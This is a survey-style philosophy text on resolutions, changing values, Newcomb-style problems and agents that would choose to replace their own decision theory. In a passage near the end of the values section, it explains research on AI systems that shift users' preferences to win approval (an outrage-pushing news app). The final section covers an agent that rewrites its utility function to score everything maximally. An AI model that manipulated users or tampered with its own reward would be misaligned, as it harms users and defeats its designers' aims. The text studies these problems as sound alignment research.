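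Sun thinks these answers give away too much. The general benefits of planning don't explain what is wrong with a single lapse, since a gambler who gives in once and then gets back on track keeps nearly all of those benefits. Sun's alternative is that a resolution gives a reason in the way that a promise does. Both create expectations that people rely on, and nobody thinks that promises raise a bootstrapping problem. Sun applies the comparison to three kinds of case:

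- **Changed circumstances.** A promise to collect someone from the airport lapses if the flight is cancelled. A donkey that has resolved to walk to one bale of hay likewise has no reason to continue if the wind blows the bale away.
- **Immoral acts.** Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do wrong creates any reason at all, but on either view it doesn't make the act right. The same holds for a resolution to steal.
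- **Foolish acts.** Someone who resolves to watch television, knowing that they ought to work, gains only a weak reason, which their reasons for working outweigh.

The third reply depends on how strong a reason a resolution gives. Sun holds that the reason is strong only when the resolution represents the person's authentic point of view, an idea taken from Bratman. Its strength then comes mostly from the aims behind the resolution, and the act of resolving adds less than the comparison with promising suggests. Resolutions also differ from promises because only you can release me from a promise to meet you, but I can apparently release myself from a resolution whenever I like, including at the moment of temptation.

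### Projects without a fixed plan

Bratman and Holton mostly discuss decisions that specify exactly what to do. Schwenkler describes a less specific decision, to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. The writer fetches coffee, reads a chapter, tidies the bibliography and answers some emails. Each of these is compatible with finishing the section, but by noon the writer has added only a paragraph and a footnote. The writer never changed their mind, so refusing to reconsider would not have helped. Anticipating regret would not have helped either, because the writer expected to finish.

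Schwenkler draws here on Sergio Tenenbaum, who argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions should play a much smaller role in the theory of rationality, and actions a larger one. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have applied a similar view to Quinn's self-torturer, who earns money by turning up an electric current step by step. His aims, to be richer and to live without much pain, are both vague, like the aim of writing a book. Taking one day off won't prevent the book from being written, and turning the dial up one step won't ruin the self-torturer's life, but doing either often enough will.

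Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a vague aim requires a person to do enough for it over the whole period, but permits them to do something else at many particular moments. On their view, the self-torturer makes no mistake if he planned to stop at setting 50 and goes on to 51. He goes wrong only if he keeps treating the next step as harmless until he is in agony.

This account of what the self-torturer must achieve is convincing, but it gives him little help in deciding when to stop, because at every setting he still prefers the next one. A fixed limit, even an arbitrary one, gives him an occasion to stop. Sun reports Chrisoula Andreou's suggestion that resolutions can serve as "anchor points" even when people break them, since someone who overshoots a limit of one episode may still stop well before the end of the series. A fixed plan can therefore be useful even if rationality does not require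 it.

### Trials of if-then plans

Psychologists have tested whether a more specific plan helps people do what they already intend. These plans, called implementation intentions, link a cue to a response. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, give the example of a person who plans to go out and buy a salad if they get hungry at work. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), the chosen situation then controls the start of the action. This resembles Holton's advice, because the person does not have to decide again when the situation arises.

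Researchers usually report the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found an average of 0.65. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, this means the average planner did better than about 74% of people without a plan. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found an average of 0.36, or 0.27 for changes in behaviour alone. Plans worked better when people rehearsed them and were highly motivated.

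Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so even these averages may be too high. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives two corrections for the 2024 average. Trim-and-fill, which adds estimates for studies that seem to be missing, leaves it at 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over several models of publication bias, cuts it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. The lower figure deserves more weight because trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals favour statistically significant results. At 0.15, the average planner does better than about 56% of people without a plan.

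More specialised reviews show a similar pattern. *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change* (Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues) combined 266 trials with 369,930 participants and found effects between 0.19 and 0.37 on self-reported behaviour. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an average effect of 0.31. Excluding small studies with unusually large effects lowered this to 0.18, while excluding studies with a high risk of bias raised it to 0.52.

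Melum and Martiny-Huenger counted only strict if-then plans and compared them with control groups that researchers had also encouraged to eat better. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, the planners reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than the controls. The effect is small, but writing one sentence takes little effort. The trials cannot show whether the plans worked by stopping people from reconsidering or just by reminding them of their intentions.

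## Choosing when one's own values will change

Homer's resolution to run serves an aim he will have again once he is out of bed. Other aims are lost permanently, and a person who foresees this has to decide whether to act on values they will soon no longer hold.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

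This is precommitment without the usual justification. Someone who makes a friend promise never to give them cigarettes can say that addiction will cloud their judgement, but the middle-aged landowner is sober and well informed. He and his younger self sincerely hold different values. Bratman's no-regret condition does not help either, since the older man will never be glad that he kept to the plan.

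### Who can release the wife

Parfit thinks that a person of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to him, whatever those promises said. A general who orders an attack at dawn, and tells his troops to ignore any later order, can still call it off. So if the wife is still bound by her promise, it must be because she made it, in some sense, to somebody else.

Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe this. On his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness, such as shared memories, intentions and convictions, which comes in degrees. Where the connections are weak, we can speak of successive selves, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The young man she married has in this sense ceased to exist, so he cannot release her from her promise.

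*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) objects that Parfit also thinks one self cannot bind another by a promise. If so, the young Russian has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. The wife has aged twenty years too, and may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that if her husband's change of ideals resembles a death, she is his widow, and so cannot revoke a document that only his wife can revoke.

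Parfit could answer that giving property away differs from promising, since a gift still binds the heirs after the giver dies. But the young man does not yet own the land, so this answer doesn't fit the case well. The example explains why the wife feels loyal to her young husband, but not why he was entitled to decide. Doctors and families face a similar question when a person with dementia contradicts earlier wishes.

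Parfit also argues that it cannot be irrational to care less about parts of one's future to which one is less closely connected. This allows the young Russian to favour his present ideals, but does not specify by how much.

### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

Unlike the Russian, the people Paul (2015) considers in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* do not know what they will come to want. Someone deciding whether to have a first child usually tries to imagine what it would be like and compares that with life without children. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way, whichever option they pick.

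Paul's argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she does not know what seeing red is like until she leaves. Paul thinks a person without children is in the same position. Having a child is "epistemically transformative", because only the experience can teach someone what it is like. For most people it is also "personally transformative", because it changes what they care about most.

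Someone who cannot know the value of having a child, even approximately, cannot calculate its expected utility. Rules for choosing without probabilities do not help either. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so a person must know the values of the outcomes to apply it.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can still choose rationally by relying on what others, such as parents, report about its value. Other philosophers treat the problem as uncertainty about one's own utilities. Suppose a childless life is worth 4 to someone. After hearing from parents much like them, they think there is a 70% chance that having a child would be worth 10 and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. Having a child then has an expected utility of 5.5, which they can calculate without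 imagining what it would be like.

Paul answered in 2015 that nobody can reasonably narrow down the possible utilities or their probabilities. That is hard to accept when there are millions of parents to ask. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, also reports a meta-analysis that found people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones.

Paul (2019) gives a better answer in *Reply to Symposiasts*. She grants that expert advice can supply the missing values, but points out that the people giving it have already been changed by the experience. People seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that is no reason to have one. Parents can tell you how you would feel as a parent, but you may not care now about pleasing the person you would become.

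Paul proposes that people should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Villiger lists several objections, including that the question does not help someone choose between two transformative options. It is also unclear why the unknown experience could not outweigh the value of discovery if, as Paul holds, it could outweigh every other consideration.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

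Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose chief executive changes over time. Whoever is in charge now decides on behalf of all the selves. The present self uses its own probabilities, but the utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that past, present and future selves give it:

*U* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1

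In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She has always valued making her own decisions, so police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and conservation work is worth 6. If she joins the police, she expects to adopt the values of the job, and police work would then be worth 18 to her. Conservation work would not change her values, so it would still be worth 6.

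| Weight on the later police officer's values | Police | Conservation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 6 | Police |

The advice changes at a weight of one quarter. It also depends on measuring all the selves' utilities on one scale, just as temperatures must be in the same unit before they can be averaged. If the later utility of 18 were only 9 on that scale, Aneri should join the police only if the weight were above four sevenths.

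Pettigrew takes the weights from Parfit's idea of connectedness and names three sources:

- **Sacrifice.** Blandine practised music for years and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and came to prefer physics. Her earlier selves' efforts won her the university place she now has, so she may give their wishes some weight.
- **Shared memories and beliefs.** These usually fade with time, so distant selves usually count for less.
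- **Shared values.** Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects to prefer leaving it to his children when he retires. The further his later values lie from his present ones, the less they count, so his later self cannot win simply by wanting the money more intensely.

These considerations do not determine an exact weight. Pettigrew's summary of the theory, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), says that they leave "a lot of wiggle room". If both 0.2 and 0.3 are reasonable weights, Aneri may take either job, and the method does little more than explain why she finds the choice hard.

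Averaging the values of one's different selves does not make a person dynamically consistent either. Suppose the Russian's young and middle-aged selves each value their own preferred use of the land at 10 and the other's at 0, and each gives its own values a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The young man scores giving the land away at 7 and keeping it at 3. The older man's scores are the reverse, so he asks his wife to revoke the document. They would agree if the weights did not depend on who was choosing, for example if both gave 0.6 to the young man's values. But Pettigrew's weights depend on how close each self is to the present one, so they change over time. In discussing weights that decline with time, Pettigrew argues that being open to exploitation does not imply irrationality.

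Pettigrew also concedes that the advice can change with how finely a person describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves ever cares about, which would be difficult for someone choosing a career.

### Present values, later values and aspiration

A simpler view counts only present values. According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs argues that standard decision theory already works this way, which makes a transformative choice an ordinary choice with a lot of uncertainty. On this view, the young Russian should give the land away, and his older self should take it back if he can.

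Choosing by one's present values seems too simple in Pettigrew's example of Erik. Erik can pay £50 today for a trip, to be taken when he is ninety, to a theme park full of frightening rides. He would love it now but will probably hate it then. A defender of present values can reply that Erik now wants his older self to have a good time, and the rides are only a means to that. This reply works for Erik, but it protects a later self only to the extent that the present self cares about it.

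Letting later values decide is also a problem, because a choice can change a person's values so that they approve of it. Suppose someone choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one will prefer whichever they read. After reading the bleak novel, they would value having read it at 3 and having read the cheerful one at 1. After reading the cheerful novel, they would value having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 5. They would be glad of either choice. Pettigrew argues that the relevant comparison is between the 3 and the 9, and that someone who reasons "I'll be glad I did it" compares the wrong pair, such as the 3 and the 1. For the same reason, Bratman's test is safe only where keeping a resolution does not create the gladness that justifies it.

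It can be hard to tell changed values from temptation. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest when he is terrified on his deathbed, and Brenda, an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then has a fatal accident. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his old values and that fear is interfering with them, while Brenda has really changed and may call the priest. This seems right, but since both want a priest at the end, it relies on an account of how each came to want one.

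The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in her 2018 book *Aspiration* that people often work their way into new values. She rejects the picture of one self choosing for another. A student may take a music class to come to love music, without yet seeing what there is to love. The student has a reason to attend, but knows that she does not yet fully grasp it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as also changing people gradually, from a smile to a coffee to a dinner, with no single step that transforms anyone.

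Callard's account suits changes that a person wants. Pettigrew's Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, has a reason to spend time with a more playful friend, and does not seem to need a calculation across selves. The account is less useful for the Russian, who dreads the change and will do nothing to bring it about.

### How well people foresee the change

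All of these views, except the one that counts only present values, require predicting what the person will later want. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages thought they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but would change relatively little over the next ten. They called this the end-of-history illusion. Economists describe a related error, projection bias, in which people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones.

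In a simple model of projection bias, the forecast lies between present utility and true future utility. If Aneri's forecast is halfway between 2 and 18, she expects police work to be worth 10 to her later self. With a weight of 0.3 on that self, police work scores 4.4, so she chooses conservation, though she would have chosen police work with an accurate forecast.

The gap Quoidbach and his colleagues found between recalled and expected change does not show which judgement is mistaken, since people may exaggerate how much they have already changed. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected less change than they recalled, while Chinese participants expected about as much as they recalled. The British participants also felt further from their past selves, and seem to have inferred from this that they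 had changed more.

Some forecasts of stability may be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change. A meta-analysis of actual personality development finds roughly that pattern, with openness levelling off after adolescence.

Comparing beliefs with records gives better evidence of underestimation. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They measured the actual changes using eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Participants rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, but in the surveys the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction,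 health and income, and often more. The misconception seemed specific to personality. Participants were also judging people in general, and someone might be wrong about the average but right about themselves.

A direct test would record people's forecasts before a major change and ask the same people again afterwards. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project of this kind, in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth.

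### When someone else can change the values

Governments sometimes steer choices without forbidding anything, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who called this nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed.

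AI systems that learn from their users' reactions raise the same problem, because a system may be able to get a better reaction by changing the user. Programmers often model such a system's task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states of the world, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each move. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, replaces the fixed reward with a family of reward functions, *R*_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently wants. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event can be good by one version of the person's values and bad by another.

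Suppose a news app can show its reader either calm reporting or outrage on each of ten days. At the start, the reader values a day of calm reporting at 5 and a day of outrage at 2. After a single day of outrage, the reader permanently values outrage at 9 and calm reporting at 1.

| Values used to judge each day | Ten days of calm reporting | Ten days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at the start | 50 | 20 |
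| The reader's on that day | 50 | 83 |
| The reader's at the end | 50 | 90 |

An app that maximises satisfaction day by day will therefore make the reader angry, and so will one that aims for approval at the end. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can systematically reward this kind of questionable influence when people's preferences can change.

Judging everything by the reader's original values avoids this, but it also keeps those values fixed. If the new taste were for chamber music instead of outrage, the numbers could be the same, and many readers would want the app to introduce them to it. A more cautious rule would let the app depart from its usual output only when doing so is better by both the old and the new values. The two conflict in both examples, so the app could never introduce the outrage or the music.

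Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose values can change. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too risk-averse to be practical. They concluded that such trade-offs seem inherent in choosing any objective. In the example, outrage differs from chamber music in how the reader came to want it and whether they would have agreed to the change beforehand, and the table includes neither.

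## Decision theories that would choose to replace themselves

Parfit's young Russian binds his later self because that self will want different things. An agent whose wants never change may also have reason to bind its later self, if it expects its decision rule to lead to choices that satisfy those wants poorly. A commitment device settles one later choice, whereas an agent that could rewrite its decision rule would settle all its later choices at once. The rule it would write is its successor theory.

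Philosophers test theories of rational choice by imagining an agent who follows one and knows which decisions may be coming, then asking whether the agent would do better to switch to a different theory before any of those decisions arises. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a theory self-undermining if adopting it is irrational by its own standard, and self-recommending otherwise. Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because it could hardly be irrational to use the correct account of rationality.

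### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. The person knows all this, including that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

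Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers, although both maximise expected utility. An evidential agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that it performs the act, so its choice counts as evidence about the prediction:

- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. A causal agent considers only what its act would cause, and nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *q* is the chance that the box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that each line of reasoning seems valid. Without settling that dispute, we can ask which decision rule each agent would choose if it could choose beforehand.

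### The causal agent's successor

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and the predictor will examine it on Tuesday. The agent's choice on Monday affects what the predictor finds, so causal reasoning favours becoming a one-boxer. If the agent stays as it is, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it becomes a one-boxer, it can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the change.

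Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same reversal in a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too and the agent would get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, its preferences are the same, but it treats the copy's choice as something it can no longer affect. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects and sees no reason to rewrite itself.

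The successor takes one box only when the predictor examines the agent after the rule is installed. Suppose the agent installs the rule on Monday, and one predictor examined it on Sunday while another will do so on Tuesday. On Monday the agent can no longer affect whether Sunday's predictor filled its box, so by its own reasoning taking only that box would forgo $1,000. It therefore installs a rule that takes both boxes from Sunday's predictor and one box from Tuesday's.

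Rewriting helps the agent only if the prediction depends on it. A predictor who makes a forecast next week from a copy of the agent's code taken last Sunday therefore belongs with the earlier predictors. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this limit is expensive. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If the agent can rewrite itself before he obtains its code, it will make itself refuse such demands, and he will leave it alone. If he already has the code, he will release the virus and the agent will pay.

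Now suppose the researcher already has the old code and will work only from that. By causal reasoning, rewriting itself can't change what he concludes about the agent. If he releases the virus, an agent that refuses to pay loses $150 million and one that pays loses $100 million. The agent therefore declines to rewrite itself, and if it is sure that he will release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on an AI system to repair its own decision rule, since a system that reasons causally would keep this weakness.

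A causal agent might one-box without replacing its decision theory if the predictor works by simulating it, because the agent then can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines this possibility. If the agent is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, choosing one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better as long as the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. This reasoning works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, and it doesn't apply when the predictor relies on statistics instead of a simulation.

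### When an evidential agent would bind itself

An evidential agent needs no commitment device in the standard Newcomb problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that this changes if both boxes are transparent. The agent can then see what the boxes contain, so its choice is no longer evidence about their contents. If it sees the million, it gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If the million is missing, taking both is again better by $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes both whatever it sees, and since the predictor expects this, the agent usually finds one box empty.

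Before looking, an evidential agent would bind itself to take only one box, because the commitment would be strong evidence that the million is there. It would do so even if the predictor had already filled the box or left it empty, whereas a causal agent would bind itself only before the prediction.

| When the chance to bind comes, with transparent boxes | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
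| Before the prediction | Binds itself to one box | Binds itself to one box |
| After the prediction, before looking | Does not | Binds itself to one box |
| After looking | Does not | Does not |

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the evidential agent's unbound choice is much harder to defend. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains these rules.

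Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one. The evidential agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent disposed to pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, because it loses $100 million with probability 99.6% and $150 million otherwise. An agent disposed to refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. An evidential agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million in advance to become one that refuses. A causal agent refuses without having to bind itself.

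### Choosing a policy before the information

An agent could do what it would have bound itself to do, without actually binding itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. A policy assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. The agent chooses the best policy using the beliefs it had before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has actually seen. The evidential agent would then take one transparent box and ignore the researcher's message. Such rules are "updateless" because the agent does not revise its ranking of policies after observing something. Wei Dai proposed the best-known version in 2009.

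Policy selection resembles resolute choice, and both violate separability. But a resolute planner carries out a plan it adopted earlier. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's predictor while standing in front of the boxes has no such plan, so resoluteness does not determine what to do. An updateless agent in that position follows the policy it judges would have been best from an earlier standpoint, even though it had not considered the problem then.

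The difficulty is deciding how early that standpoint should be. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a causal agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. If the agent follows the policy that was best before its first decision, it takes one box, because Thursday comes before the scan. If the peppermint is left out, the first decision is Saturday's and the agent takes both boxes, even though the peppermint should not affect that choice.

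Moving the standpoint back to the agent's creation removes the peppermint problem, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would still give in to the researcher who works from its original code. They therefore propose that the agent also choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in its copies and in accurate predictions of it. Such an agent cooperates with its copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The idea requires an account of what would be true if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory one.

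### Boxes for sale

Two-boxers usually end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but they don't lose money they already had. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a problem in which an agent who follows causal decision theory loses some of their own money.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average it is worth 75 cents and buying it loses 25 cents.

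A causal agent buys one anyway. Its choice cannot move the money, so it relies on the probabilities it held before choosing. The seller can't have predicted that it would buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3. The two boxes' probabilities of containing $3 must then add up to at least 1, which means one box has a probability of at least ½ and seems worth at least $1.50. After paying, the agent takes its purchase as evidence that the box is probably empty, and it regrets buying.

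Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The agent predicts its own choice on Tuesday as it would predict anyone else's, so it expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents. It pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

If the agent could commit itself on Monday to a course of action for both days, it would save the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. But it would not commit itself to buying nothing. It can no longer influence Sunday's prediction, so committing to buy the more promising box seems to gain at least 50 cents. It would commit itself to buying neither box only if it could do so before Sunday.

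Causal theorists can deny that anyone could predict a causal agent this well, but the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer still buys and loses about 5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly. A buyer could toss a coin to be unpredictable, but a seller who saw the toss could empty both boxes.

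Another reply is that an agent may reasonably judge a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would bind itself before the prediction but take both boxes afterward, because the agent can then no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation, and evidential agents need a similar one when the boxes are transparent. But nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction is fixed on both days, and the agent changes its view only because Tuesday's choice has become its present one, which is a strong objection to the 20-cent payment.

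Some causal theorists would revise the theory, for example by allowing only ratifiable acts, which are those that still look best to an agent who knows it is about to perform them. But none of the three options is ratifiable, because an agent about to buy one box would rather buy the other, and an agent about to buy neither expects money in both. A worst-case rule avoids the purchase if the agent considers a range of probabilities, some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, since taking both pays $1,000 more under every probability. But worst-case choosers sometimes pay to avoid free information, so this revision exposes them to another kind of loss.

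### Whether wanting to change is a defect

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend standard decision theory against the objection that it leads to losses that binding would prevent. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any one piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she accepts each one and ends with −9. If she could bind herself to take the first hundred and stop, she would get almost 1. They conclude that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, but that lacking it is not irrational.

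Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers and rejects a general version of this defence, on which a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would also protect causal decision theory from the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, since a causal agent who can bind itself in time also gets the million. Other philosophers had similarly excused theories whose bad results arise only for agents who cannot choose at random, and Meacham thinks both excuses fail for similar reasons. A theory of choice should guide the agents who actually face the problem, and many of them can neither randomise nor bind themselves.

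A causal theorist can instead distinguish which acts are rational from which dispositions are worth having. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz holds that someone who foresees Newcomb's problem should bind themselves to one-boxing, but that nobody can rationally decide to one-box when the time comes. A bound agent takes one box without deciding anything. Parfit's example of Moe and the robber supports this view. Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin depends on rejecting the distinction.

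Schwarz also denies that one-boxing is the better disposition in general. In a variant he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but those disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000 and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. A reader replied that people judge each other's character every day when deciding whom to trust, which rewards something like one-boxing, while demons like this one are rare. Schwarz answered that people also care about integrity and about each other, so fewer of these dealings are really Newcomb problems. Which rule an agent should install therefore depends partly on which predictors it is likely to meet, which cannot be settled by argument alone.

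### Risk rules that reject themselves

Rhoda follows a risk-weighted rule, which gives the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) show that rules like hers can lead a person to choose a different rule merely because she is unsure which decision she will face, even when no predictor is involved.

Their example uses the first Allais tree, with prizes in pounds. Rhoda has an 11% chance of facing the choice between a sure £1 million and the gamble, and otherwise she gets £1 million. But here she has to tell her stockbroker in advance which option to pick. She tells him to play safe, although she would gamble if she faced the choice herself. By her own rule, she should prefer a stockbroker who does not follow it.

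Someone who would play safe at the choice itself has no conflict in this case, but does if the other 89% pays nothing, because the usual Allais preferences then favour telling the stockbroker to gamble. Pettigrew and colleagues compare the situation to David Lewis's joke about a consumer magazine that recommends a rival and rates itself unacceptable. They distinguish it from paying, before the prediction, for a pill that makes one a one-boxer. The pill changes what the predictor puts in the box, but Rhoda's instructions don't affect which decision arises or what the options are worth.

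An expected-utility maximiser would not prefer another way of choosing to its own. The value of a way of choosing is its average value over the decisions that may come up, and picking the best option in each decision makes that average as high as possible. This argument assumes that the agent's acts neither influence nor give evidence about the state of the world, so it does not apply to Newcomb's problem. Good's theorem about free evidence has a similar proof.

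A defender of Rhoda could object that the figures of 11% and 89% were picked to cause trouble. Pettigrew and colleagues respond with calculations for choices between two acts in a world with two possible states, varying the probabilities of the states, the spread of the acts' possible utilities, and the exponent in the function that turns probabilities into weights. In the cases they describe, the person would always prefer to choose by a rule with a different exponent from her own. They don't prove a general theorem, so a risk-weighted rule may still recommend itself under some patterns of uncertainty.

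Rhoda could also avoid the problem by being resolute, since she would then play safe when she came to choose, as she told her stockbroker to. But this has the same awkward implication as Machina's reply.

The worst-case rule for imprecise credences also recommends against its own use in some cases. The permissive rule, which let Sally refuse both of Elga's bets, has a milder problem. If she had to fix her choices in advance, without knowing which bet was coming, the same rule would not let her refuse both and would require her to use one probability for both bets. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how she would then differ from an expected-utility maximiser who was free to pick any probability in the set.

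### Agents that can rewrite their own code

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents that choose both an act and the policy or utility function they will use next at every step. One example is a program that plays chess for a reward and discovers it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score.

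The program's choice depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges each later situation by the utility function it will have then, it makes the replacement and no longer cares about chess. Someone who says "I'll be glad I did it" reasons the same way. If it uses its present function but assumes that its present policy will stay in control whatever it rewrites, it is indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and may damage itself by accident. Like a naive planner, it mispredicts its own conduct. If it uses its present function and correctly predicts how its rewritten self would act, it declines because the new self would play bad chess.

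Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of this last kind makes only harmless changes to itself if it starts with an optimal policy. A rewrite that made it act worse in a situation that might arise would score lower than keeping the old policy. The agent may still change what it would do in situations that its own choices rule out.

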